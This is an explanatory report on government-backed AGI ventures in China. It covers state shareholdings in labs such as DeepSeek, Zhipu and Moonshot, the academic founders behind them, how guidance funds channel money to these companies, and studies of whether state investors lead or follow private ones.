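# Government-backed AGI ventures in China and the academics who found and join them

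## What counts as a government-backed AGI venture in China?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Some of the Chinese organisations trying to build it are research institutes that the government founded and funds. Others are companies, often with university researchers among their founders or staff, and government bodies or state-owned firms hold shares in many of these companies. Most of these organisations are government-backed in some sense, but the backing can range from running an institute outright to owning a fraction of one percent of a start-up through a fund that somebody else manages.

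The organisations do not share one idea of the goal either. Fortune (2025) sets a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as a machine that equals or outdoes people at every cognitive task. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that trains language models, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he still meant to reach AGI, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a very different programme in the inland city of Wuhan that also aims at AGI. There, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the electronics firm Huawei and a Peking University consortium are putting AI services into the city's businesses and running a "social simulator". The idea is that an AI with values the Communist Party has set in advance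 will grow more intelligent by dealing with a real environment.

### Terms

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models close to the best in the world. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. A state investor is a fund or company that is owned by a central, provincial, city or district government and buys shares in other firms. China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, is a state investor when it buys shares in a start-up.

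DeepSeek's 2026 fundraising illustrates three financial terms that come up often. A limited partnership is an investment vehicle in which the manager makes decisions and votes, while the other partners supply money. DeepSeek's commercial investors put their money into such partnerships, and the manager is a firm in which Liang holds 99%, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. A lock-up is a period during which an investor may not sell; in DeepSeek's first round it was reportedly five years. A post-money valuation is a company's value just after an investment, including the new money. Press reports that 刘 relays, and that DeepSeek has not confirmed, put the second round at about 105.5 billion yuan and the post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion. On those figures, the new investors bought roughly 17% of the company (105.5 divided by 615.5).

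### The actors

| Actor | Examples | Part in AGI ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | Ministry of Science and Technology; National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | Funds research projects; buys shares |
| City and district governments | Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen | Write local support policies; finance investment funds |
| State institutes | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory | Do research; train people who later join companies |
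| Universities | Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan | Employ and train founders; sometimes hold shares |
| State-owned companies | China Mobile, China Telecom | Buy shares; can supply computing and customers |
| Start-ups | Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Naive AI | Build and sell models |
| Large technology firms | Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei | Build their own models; several also finance start-ups |

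The first six start-ups in the table are the "six AI tigers", a nickname from 2023 and 2024 for the leading young developers of language models. The list predates DeepSeek's fame and is now out of date. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, which sells ownership data traced from Chinese corporate filings, drops Baichuan and 01.AI and adds DeepSeek, for a list of five. Their most regular outside backer is Tencent, which has invested in all five. Alibaba has invested in three. Both investors also compete with these companies by training their own frontier models.

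Totals for a city's AI industry need care for the same reason. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the capital received more than 30% of all Chinese AI financing in the first half of 2026. That figure covers financing for the whole industry, so it doesn't measure how much the state put in.

### Four degrees of state backing

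Institutes founded by a government are at one end of the range. The standard example is BAAI, a non-profit in Beijing that WireScreen lists as state-controlled. It has no founder with a majority stake and no venture investors waiting for a stock-market listing. The United States treats it as a strategic body and in March 2025 added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names.

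Another kind of government-backed venture is the university spin-off with many state shareholders. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. WireScreen, citing the company's prospectus, reports that government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu and Tsinghua owns another 3.5%. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together hold 30.2%. Zhipu has a reputation as the state's own start-up, although public bodies hold a fairly small share of it.

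DeepSeek is an example of a privately financed lab that later took a state stake. The Information reported that Liang's personal wealth funded it entirely until June 2026. In July, a registry change showed the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%, according to the Chinese finance site 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). More state money arrived in the autumn. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 杨 (2026) reports from the November filings that China Mobile held 7.7% of the second-round partnership and China Telecom held 2.9%. Press accounts say that state capital made up 27% of that round. If the figure is right, the state's share of the round bought under 5% of DeepSeek (27% of the round's 17% stake).

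The lowest degree of government backing is a start-up with no disclosed state investor, such as Naive AI. Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua, founded it in February 2026, and within months it had raised $400 million at a valuation above $1.4 billion. In *A Tsinghua Professor’s Stealth LLM Startup Hits $1.4 Billion Valuation*, Osawa attributes both figures to one unnamed person with direct knowledge. *清华副教授代季峰创办的Naive.AI发布首个开源模型，消息称累计融资约27亿元* (2026), on the Chinese finance site 金融界, relays the names of four investors, none of them a government body: Tencent, HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), IDG Capital and Matrix Partners China.

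Finding no disclosed state investor is only weak evidence that a company has none, as Moonshot AI shows. The Beijing company behind Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced the thirteen to their ultimate owners and found eighteen government bodies that together indirectly hold 18.1%. The largest holder is the National Council for Social Security Fund, the national pension reserve, with 7.4%. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, and the smallest holder, a district office, has 0.1%. Nobody has published a comparable tracing for Naive AI.

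News coverage can also miss state money that a founder has publicly acknowledged. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left the company in March 2026 and announced a Shanghai start-up called Pragmatik Labs five months later. News reports named the venture firms and Tencent as investors. Lin had also thanked the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, a 10-billion-yuan fund that the city government finances entirely, but The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* found that the major coverage had left it out.

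The four degrees rank ventures by how they began and how openly the state backs them, not by how much of them it owns. By WireScreen's figures, the supposedly private Moonshot has more than three times as much government ownership as Zhipu.

That comparison also has weaknesses. Zhipu's percentage comes from a prospectus, while Moonshot's is WireScreen's own calculation. Moonshot's figure also covers only the Chinese operating company, because a holding company registered abroad files nothing in China, and the founders and venture investors may hold different stakes in the wider group. WireScreen's 18.1% excludes state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance funds (3.6%), which use public money to attract other investors, and WireScreen warns against adding them to it. The 18.1% does include 7.4 points held by a pension reserve, which invests in Moonshot through a growth fund and may only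 be seeking a financial return.

### What the backing consists of

A state can support a company in ways other than buying shares. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus*, the law scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) treat the Chinese state as an investor, a buyer and a regulator at once, and each role gives officials a different kind of power over companies.

When a government body holds equity in a company, its voting rights matter more than the size of its stake. A government body that invests in Moonshot through someone else's partnership has an economic interest but no say, because the partnership's manager votes. The national AI fund's 0.28% stake in DeepSeek is reportedly the only outside stake from the first round that carries a vote. Reuters reported this in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information, but could not verify it.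 Even with a vote, the fund cannot outvote the founder, who held 81.6% according to WireScreen's August 2026 estimate. The vote is more plausibly valuable for the access that comes with it.

Government grants fund research without changing who owns a company. At Xiamen University, Luo Gen was responsible for a large model called Siyuan, which came out of a major project of the Ministry of Science and Technology. He later worked at the state-founded Shanghai AI Laboratory and is now one of the eight people whom the technology site 雷峰网 describes as Naive AI's core team, in *7个月融4亿美刀背后，站着代季峰8人团*. Several of the others worked at the same laboratory. Public money therefore helped train Naive AI's staff, although the state has no known share in the company.

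Many Chinese labs are shorter of computing power than of money, and a state investor may be able to provide it. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the state-run China Daily that state investors bring "access to computing power, data resources and industrial ecosystems", as Cheng (2026) reported in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*. Wang expected China Mobile's investment in Moonshot to bring the lab steadier computing and perhaps hundreds of millions of telephone customers. These are a commentator's expectations, and no contract terms are public. A lab that did train on a partner's machines would depend on that partner and have to consider its wishes, including which country's chips to use.

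Public contracts give officials the same power as any other customer to ask for features or stop buying. *China's AI Start-ups as National Champions* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argues that a stock-market listing signals official confidence in a young company and makes it easier for the company to sell to the government. Its examples are mostly chip designers, but Zhipu and MiniMax listed in the same month, and the same reasoning applies to them.

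Political approval is the form of government backing that affects the most companies, because it doesn't depend on the state having contributed anything. Most of these start-ups began with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, that sat above a Chinese operating company. Regulators came to dislike this structure. StepFun dismantled its version under regulatory pressure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step, according to WireScreen. A shareholder vote could not have put this pressure on several companies at once. Start-ups with no state investor on record, such as Naive AI, are as exposed to it as any other company in the country.

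### Who founded the labs

The founders of China's best-known AI labs are a mixed group, though Zhipu and Naive AI can give the impression that professors run the field.

| Lab | Founder or co-founder | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie | Taught computer science at Tsinghua |
| Naive AI | Dai Jifeng | Microsoft Research Asia, then the AI company SenseTime; at Tsinghua since 2022 |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Studied at Tsinghua; doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2019 |
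| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Ran High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | Microsoft |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | First head of Microsoft Research Asia; chairs the venture firm Sinovation Ventures |
| Pragmatik Labs | Lin Junyang | Alibaba |

Strictly speaking, an academic founder is someone who held a research post at a university or institute when founding the company or shortly before. Tang and Dai qualify, but Liang, Jiang, Lee and Lin came from finance or large firms. Yang is harder to classify because he published two widely used language-model papers during his doctorate but founded Moonshot four years after finishing it. WireScreen's roster lists only the current companies of Yan Junjie (MiniMax) and Wang Xiaochuan (Baichuan).

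Even cases that seem clear can be ambiguous. Headlines call Naive AI a professor's start-up, and Dai holds a post at Tsinghua. But he spent the eight years before taking that post in industry, at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory from 2014 and at SenseTime from 2019, and two of his colleagues at Naive AI worked with him at SenseTime.

Microsoft is arguably as much the common origin of this industry as any university. WireScreen analysed a list of fifty-two leading figures in Chinese AI that the news site The Wire China drew up in February 2025. Sixteen had worked at Microsoft, far more than at any other employer. Four in five held doctorates, and five were working at Tsinghua. Journalists chose the names for prominence, and the list mixes founders with officials, professors and chip executives, so it can't be used to estimate rates among founders in general.

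More of these companies have founders who trained at universities than founders who came straight from university jobs. Tang supervised Yang at Tsinghua and in 2014 recommended him for a scholarship as the most talented student he had met in recent years, according to InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026). The two now run or have helped build competing labs, Zhipu and Moonshot, and government money has gone into both.

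## How do government priorities become money for AI companies?

Public money usually reaches a Chinese AI company through an investment fund. The central government names the technologies it favours in national plans, ministries and local governments set up funds for those technologies, and fund managers pick the companies. Officials have the most influence over the choice of technologies and, at least on paper, very little over the choice of companies.

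### AGI in the national plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its main AI strategy in July 2017. The term AGI does not appear in it, as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows. The closest it comes is in lists of research topics, such as computing modelled on the brain and machine learning with "strong generalization capabilities", and in the aim of building human-machine systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Its headline targets were for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. To finance its plans, the strategy combined public spending on basic research with venture funds and partnerships that would bring in outside investment.

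The Chinese State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as "AI Plus", also does not mention AGI. Its targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents due to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In a short passage on funding, the State Council directs officials to build up "patient capital" (investment that can wait years for a return), improve how they assess the state's own AI investments, and make it easier for investors to sell their stakes.

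The phrase "general AI" finally appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The national legislature passed the plan on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In Euclera's English translation, the government will encourage work on AI agents, robots and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the draft as exploring "development paths of artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

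Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), from a firm that tracks Chinese policy, calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The change is real but small, since AGI gets one clause in a chapter about computing power, algorithms and data, with no deadline, budget or definition. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan favours spreading practical AI through the economy over an exclusive focus on frontier research. A fund manager can now cite the national plan to justify backing a lab that aims at AGI, but the plan contains much more support for backing factory software.

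The plan is more specific about how companies will get money. It commits the government to expanding venture capital, names one national fund as a main channel, and promises help with stock listings, bond sales and public purchasing.

### How a guidance fund works

Government guidance funds, which official texts call government investment funds, make most of the share purchases that put these plans into effect. The State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025) sets out the basic procedure.

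The State Council approves national funds that use central money, while provinces and large cities approve their own. The founding government then puts in capital from its budget or has a state-owned company contribute on its behalf. The Fujian provincial finance department's fund rules (2025) allow the money to come from the general budget, special government funds or the budget for state-owned capital.

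Next, the government hires a professional manager, in principle through open competition. The manager looks for partners to add what Chinese documents call "social capital". According to the translator's note to the State Council text, this term covers anything outside government budgets, including investment by state-owned companies and state banks as well as private money. A city can therefore announce that its fund has attracted a large amount of social capital when much of that money belongs to other parts of the state.

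Many guidance funds are funds of funds. They invest only in smaller sub-funds, each with its own manager and partners, and the sub-funds buy shares in companies. Officials may track the investments and appoint observers, but the State Council forbids them to interfere in individual investment decisions. The same State Council document also requires Communist Party leadership throughout the management of the funds, so investment decisions are not as separate from the government as they would be in a private fund.

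Cities usually want something in return for their capital. A local reinvestment requirement obliges the sub-fund to invest a certain amount in companies in the city, often a multiple of the city's own contribution. Investment in a company from elsewhere can typically count toward the requirement if the company moves its registration to the city or opens a subsidiary there. The sub-fund eventually sells its shares in the companies, through a stock listing or to another buyer, and divides the proceeds among the partners.

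In an example with invented figures, a city's fund of funds puts 300 million yuan into a sub-fund of 1 billion yuan. A state bank's investment arm adds another 300 million, and private investors supply the remaining 400 million. The city sets a reinvestment multiple of 1.5, so the sub-fund's manager must invest 450 million yuan in local companies (1.5 × 300 million).

The manager then uses 50 million yuan from the sub-fund to buy new shares in an AI start-up at a post-money valuation of 500 million, which gives the sub-fund 10% of the company. Because the city holds 30% of the sub-fund, its economic share of the start-up is 3%, but the manager votes the shares. If the sub-fund later sells the stake for 150 million yuan, the city's share is 45 million before fees and the manager's cut of the profit, compared with the 15 million it put in.

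By the official count, the city's 300 million yuan attracted 700 million yuan of social capital, or 2.33 yuan for each yuan it spent. But that 700 million included 300 million from the state bank. Private investors put in only 400 million, less than the 600 million from the city and the bank together.

### What the 2025 rules changed

Local governments ran investment funds for years without national rules. The State Council issued the first such rules in January 2025, according to *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (Yang, 2025), a report in the newspaper China Securities Journal. In mid-2024, more than 2,000 government investment funds managed about 4.5 trillion yuan. Investors with full or partial state ownership supplied over 80% of the capital committed to private equity and venture funds in the first half of that year. He Jie, a member of the national political advisory body, told the newspaper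 that the government funds overlapped heavily and attracted too little outside money.

The new rules prohibit governments from setting up funds to lure companies to their area. They encourage but do not require governments to reduce or drop local reinvestment requirements, so a city may legally keep its multiple. Counties now need permission from a higher level of government to set up a new fund, and no government should set up two funds for the same industry. Local governments may not force state companies or banks to contribute.

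Managers' fees should now also generally be based on money that partners have paid in or that the fund has invested, rather than on money promised. In the example above, a 2% annual fee on the full 1 billion yuan would be 20 million. If the partners had paid in only 400 million, the fee under the new rules would be 8 million, and the manager would have less reason to collect promises and leave them unused. The State Council also told evaluators to tolerate normal losses and to stop judging a fund by one project or one year. Officials who lose public money can face investigation, which makes them wary of young companies, most of which fail.

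Several ministries issued more rules on a trial basis in December 2025, according to the credit-rating agency Dagong's *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段* (2026). Under these rules, each province draws up a list of priority industries for its funds and may normally revise the list only once a year. Planning officials check new funds against national industrial policy, and funds that duplicate one another must adjust and eventually close. The ministries specifically warn against rushing into whatever is fashionable.

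In June 2026 the State Council went further with Document No. 54, which covers the whole private fund industry. Counties and urban districts may in principle no longer start government funds. In *从扩规模到提质量*, Wang Jinghua of Dagong (2026) expects this option to stay mostly closed for the next year or two. Local financial officials and the securities regulator must now also jointly review private fund managers before they can register as businesses.

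China Money Network's *China’s Venture Ecosystem Faces Transformation Amid Stricter Regulations and State Capital Influence* (2026) reports that no new private equity or venture capital manager won registration that month, for the first time in 12 years. A single month without registrations could reflect a backlog, since a new procedure had just begun. Yue (2026), in *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem*, sees a lasting shift in which weaker private firms leave and well-funded state investors dominate. If Yue is right, rules meant to discipline state funds will also have reduced the number of private investors those funds are supposed to attract.

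The evidence that cities have stopped using funds to recruit companies is weak. In May 2025 Xiamen's city government issued measures, citing the January rules as their basis, that set up a contest among the managers of a 5-billion-yuan fund for AI, biomedicine and other new industries. The city's future contributions depend on the results, and the managers are judged partly on how many projects settle in Xiamen.

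### The national funds

News reports often confuse three national funds. They differ in purpose, and one of them partly finances another.

| Fund | Start | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third phase of the chip "Big Fund" | 2024 | 344 billion yuan registered | Chip industry |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | AI, from computing power to applications |
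| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion yuan of central money; target of 1 trillion | Early-stage companies in many technologies |

The AI fund has a small stake in DeepSeek. Cao reported in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, citing a speech by industry ministry official Zhang Jianhua, that the state-backed firm Guozhi Investment manages the fund. Guozhi and the third Big Fund set it up together. Some of the AI fund's 60 billion yuan is therefore chip-fund money, so adding the 60 billion to the third Big Fund's 344 billion counts that part twice. Through the AI fund, money the state raised for semiconductors has probably also gone to DeepSeek, which trains language models.

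Zhang singled out robots and other machines that act in the physical world as an area for investment. The label "early-stage" has turned out to be loose, because DeepSeek was already raising billions of dollars when the fund invested.

The venture capital guidance fund is larger and has much less to do with frontier labs. When officials first announced it in March 2025, its planned size was $138 billion over 20 years, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. AI is only one of its fields, and its preliminary agreements at the launch also covered chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace and energy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025).

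At least 70% of the fund's money must go to seed or early-stage companies. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the fund favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and invests at most 50 million yuan in each. Naive AI's reported valuation of $1.4 billion is about 10 billion yuan, twenty times the 500 million yuan level. The fund could back a professor's laboratory project in its first months, but it would be of little use to a company training large models.

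The guidance fund has three tiers: a national fund company, three regional funds and at least 600 planned sub-funds. CICC Capital manages the regional fund for Beijing and its neighbours, SDIC Unity Capital manages the one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and Shenzhen Capital Group manages the one for the south, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). All three managers belong to state-owned groups. *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the fund will invest for ten years and spend another ten selling its holdings. Unlike many city funds, it has no local reinvestment requirement.

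### Announced, registered and spent

The guidance fund's 1 trillion yuan is a target. The finance ministry is supplying 100 billion, which it raised by issuing very long-term debt, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Local governments, state companies, banks and private investors would have to supply the other 900 billion. Two months after the launch, a science ministry official still called the trillion an "estimated total scale", according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

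The planning commission described each regional fund as worth more than 50 billion yuan, but company registration records list contributions of 29.6 billion for the Beijing region, 47.1 billion for the Yangtze Delta and 45.05 billion for the south, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025). These add up to about 122 billion, well short of the 150 billion the announcement implied. More partners may have joined later. Registered contributions are also promises, which partners usually pay in stages.

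Actual spending is the hardest figure to find. Zhu wrote that the regional funds had formed 49 sub-funds and 27 investment projects by the launch. China Daily, which quoted the head of the national fund company, reported that the funds had signed "investment intention agreements" with that many sub-funds and projects, but such agreements do not themselves transfer any money to companies.

Guidance funds across China also announce more money than they have. Yang reported that their combined target was 12.19 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, almost three times the 4.5 trillion yuan that government funds managed six months later. The two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same funds, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

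### City funds

Shanghai has at least two 10-billion-yuan public funds that invest in AI. One of them, the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, is an investor in Pragmatik Labs and covers six fields that the city considers important for the future. The fund runs for 15 years with a possible three-year extension, and it buys shares both directly and through sub-funds, The Next Web reported.

The other, set up in July 2024, is a fund of funds only for AI. By April 2026 it had approved investments worth more than 7 billion yuan, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), a translated article from the state magazine Outlook Weekly. The magazine also reports that a quarter of the Shanghai AI companies that raised money in 2025 had received some from this fund. Committing seventy percent of its money in under two years is fast for a public fund, although some of that money may not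 have been paid out yet.

Xuhui District, where many of Shanghai's model developers are based, has a 2-billion-yuan fund for young AI entrepreneurs. INESA, a state-owned electronics group, runs a computing fund of more than 5 billion yuan. A Shanghai start-up can therefore have a national fund, a city fund, a district fund and a state company among its owners, each through a different partnership.

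The city of Beijing has invested in Zhipu, as have other cities. Beijing also anchors the smallest of the three regional venture funds by registered contributions.

### Support other than equity

Shanghai gives out 1 billion yuan a year in computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting AI chips. Companies use a city-run platform that pools capacity from many data centres. They can pay after using it, and according to Outlook Weekly they get the discount without applying. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers very small companies up to 1 million yuan each in vouchers for computing, AI model use and training data.

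Sums like these can keep a small team going but are minor for a frontier lab. StepFun, also in Shanghai, raised more than 5 billion yuan in a single round in January 2026, five times the city's annual voucher budget. Large labs have more to gain from the big computing clusters in the five-year plan, but the plan calls only for feasibility studies of the very largest clusters.

Public contracts may be worth more, because they bring in revenue and the company gives up no shares. The five-year plan commits the government to buying more domestically developed technology and to paying for computing services. In Shanghai, the agency that oversees the city's state-owned companies published 50 practical problems from eight of them, including the port operator and Shanghai Electric, and invited AI companies to solve them. A company that takes one on gets a customer, a place to test its product and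 often data it could not obtain elsewhere. Its work also shifts toward areas such as ports and power equipment, which fit the AI Plus targets but are not closely related to AGI.

Help for staff is more modest. Xuhui pays rent subsidies of up to 2,000 yuan a month for up to three years and waives desk fees in the first year. The national plan promises better terms for researchers who take leave from a university to start a company. It also promises a larger tax deduction for research spending, which benefits any company with taxable profits, not only those that officials select.

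Easier stock listing helps the companies and the funds that invest in them. A guidance fund has to sell its shares before its term ends, and a listing gives it a public price and many buyers. Governments therefore have a financial reason to get the companies they back listed quickly. The Guangdong provincial government (2025) put support for technology listings first among its measures for developing the province's capital markets. MiniMax's listing gave a Shanghai state fund that had invested early a way to sell its shares.

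### Why cities compete for the same companies

A successful AI company brings its home city taxes, skilled jobs and prestige, and there are only a few such companies. Outlook Weekly reports that a fund manager under Shanghai International Group, a state-owned financial company, invested in MiniMax in 2023 and helped to keep it in the city. The article promotes Shanghai's success and gives no evidence that MiniMax was about to leave, but it does show that the city sees investment as a way to keep AI companies.

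The contest is political too. Xi Jinping visited Shanghai in April 2025 and urged it to lead the country in every aspect of AI. ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026) reported that Guangdong has made AI a core priority in its own plans, and that its Party secretary went to Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on the first working day after the October 2026 holiday.

Local governments even compete in their statistics. Guangdong puts its core AI industry at more than 300 billion yuan in 2025, about a quarter of the national total, which implies a national figure of roughly 1.2 trillion. Shanghai claims 637 billion yuan of output from 394 AI companies. That would be more than half of the national total, so the two governments must be counting different things.

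National planning makes the rivalry between local governments worse. When Beijing names AI as a priority, every province has a reason to put AI on its own list, and a fund that follows the list is safe from criticism. As a result, many local governments court the same technology companies with similar funds and incentives, as the translator's note to the State Council rules describes. The provincial lists introduced in December 2025 may reduce duplication within a province, but they will do less to reduce it between provinces because every list has to fit the same national catalogue.

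A city also takes a risk if it drops its reinvestment requirement while other cities keep theirs. Xiamen's taxpayers, for example, could end up paying for jobs in Shenzhen. The central government benefits wherever in China a company settles, so it would lose little by leaving the requirement out of its own venture fund. Cities have no incentive to do the same beyond the central government's encouragement.

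Venture firms have reasons to accept the cities' terms. Even multinational firms are shifting from offshore dollar funds toward partnerships with local-government funds, according to Yicai's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (November 2026).

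## Do state funds lead private investors or follow them?

State funds and private venture firms often own shares in the same Chinese AI companies. One account is that state funds invest first, and private investors take this as a sign that the company will have official support. The other is that private investors go first, and state funds buy in once the company looks like a success. Statistics on Chinese AI firms in general somewhat favour the first account, but the history of the frontier labs fits the second much better.

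The answer affects how much influence a small public stake gives the state. If private money follows the state's choices, officials can steer far more capital than they spend, and a lab they pass over may struggle to grow. If state funds follow private investors, most of the labs would exist without state money.

### Which investor arrived first

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the main statistical evidence. The economists matched deal records from two commercial databases with registration records for more than 80 million Chinese firms. Because some government funds invest through other funds, they traced the money through up to four layers of ownership until it reached an operating company. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, with $912 billion in capital, up to mid-2023.

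A company counted as an AI firm if its registered business description contained a keyword such as "machine learning" or "robotics". About 1.4 million companies qualified, and government funds had put $184 billion into 9,623 of them.

The researchers judged a company's promise by the number of AI software products it had made before its first investment, and compared funded companies with unfunded ones founded in the same year and province. Companies that took government money had made about 1.1 more products than unfunded ones, and companies that took private money about 3.1 more. Government funds were therefore choosing companies with weaker records than private investors chose. But by the end of 2023, the output of government-backed companies had grown about 507 percentage points more than that of unfunded companies, compared with about 380 points more for privately backed ones.

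Some of that advantage comes from starting with fewer products. A company that goes from one product to six has grown by 500%, while one that goes from three to fourteen has grown by only 367% but added more than twice as many products. The privately backed companies still produced more in absolute terms.

The economists found that about 71% of the 4,115 AI firms that had raised both government and private money got the government's money first. Of the 6,679 firms that had government money before any private investment, 53% later attracted a private investor. The chance of that depended on how the state had invested. The table shows the difference in that chance, in percentage points, compared with firms that got government money indirectly from a fund based in another place.

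| Type of government investment | All firms | Firms with less earlier software | Firms with more earlier software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, from a fund based in the firm's home area | +21.3 | +23.4 | +13.7 |
| Direct, from a fund based elsewhere | +16.5 | +17.6 | +11.3 |
| Indirect, from a fund based in the firm's home area | +6.9 | +7.6 | +4.7 |

In a direct investment, the government fund itself chooses the company. Private investors followed direct investments much more often than indirect ones, so Beraja and colleagues conclude that these investors respond to the government's choice and not simply to its money. The effect was also larger for companies with little software to show, where a signal would be most useful to outsiders.

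### Why the order does not settle the cause

Private investors could invest after the state without being influenced by it. In these data, they tended to back companies with more products, which young companies need time to develop. State and private investors may also have noticed the same promising company independently, with the private investors taking longer to act. Beraja and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism, and that political connections or corruption may play a part.

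The 71% figure is also hard to interpret because only about a fifth of government funds' AI deals were direct. In the rest, an intermediate fund made the purchase, and its manager may well have been a private firm. So in some cases where the government appears to have invested first, a private manager may have chosen the company, using partly public money. But it would be wrong to reclassify all of these cases as private-led, because a 2019 survey by the research firm Zero2IPO found that government departments had the final say on investments at 29% of guidance funds.

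The firms in the study are also a poor match for companies trying to build AGI. The study's keywords include "automation" and "big data", and its data end in 2023, the year DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun began.

A better test needs a change in state investment that is unrelated to the companies' prospects. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) uses the 2014 amendment to China's Budget Law, which made it harder for cities to subsidise companies. Cities that had subsidised companies most heavily had to cut back most, and they turned to venture investment instead. If a city's earlier subsidies were 1% higher relative to its economy, the number of government venture investments there rose by an extra 0.38% after the reform, and the number of private ones rose by an extra 0.35%.

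This study is the best evidence that state money draws in private money, but it doesn't show that private investors copy the state's picks. The increase was largest for deals where the two invested together. Companies could also have looked for private capital because they lost subsidies, whatever the government funds did. The study covers all industries from 2009 to 2021, so AI is only a small part of it.

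Private investors seem to follow the state in choosing industries, even if they find the companies themselves. Zhang (2025), in *The Hidden Trade-off in Public Venture Capital*, compared 280 Chinese cities over 20 years. After a city set up a government venture programme, early-stage investment rose but fewer new companies appeared overall, with more in the sectors the government supported and fewer in the others. In 22 interviews, investors, advisers and lawyers told Zhang that private firms adjust to the state's priorities to get later funding, quicker approvals and easier stock listings.

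The two studies disagree about quality. Zhang finds fewer invention patents after cities adopt these programmes, while Cheng and colleagues find that patents in the affected cities attract more citations. Both could be right, because Zhang compares having a government venture programme with not having one, whereas Cheng and colleagues study a switch from subsidies to venture investment.

### Who accepts state money, and when

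Companies also choose their investors. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023), a field experiment in China's venture capital and private equity market, found that the average firm disliked investors with government ties, mainly because it feared political interference. The best-performing firms disliked them most. *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, adds that the dislike was weaker when the investor was a local government.

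These firms manage funds rather than build AI, but if start-ups feel the same way, strong ones will hold out for private money and weaker ones will take the state's money first. That would produce much of the pattern in Beraja and colleagues' data even if state investment sent no signal to private investors.

Government investment may still help a company borrow and invest in ways that private investment doesn't. *Government Venture Capital* (2026), a seminar paper presented at Peking University's business school in Shenzhen, uses data from a large Chinese bank and finds that companies with government venture money borrowed and invested more, while those with private venture money did not. This is a correlation, but it suggests that banks may pay attention to the state's choices as well.

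Older research on guidance funds supports the second account. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, CSET, 2021) reviewed hundreds of Chinese policy documents, audits and press reports, and found that funds meant for young companies mostly invested in established ones. By one 2018 count in the state financial press, about 6% of guidance-fund investments went to seed-stage companies, 19% to start-ups, and almost three quarters to companies that were already expanding or mature.

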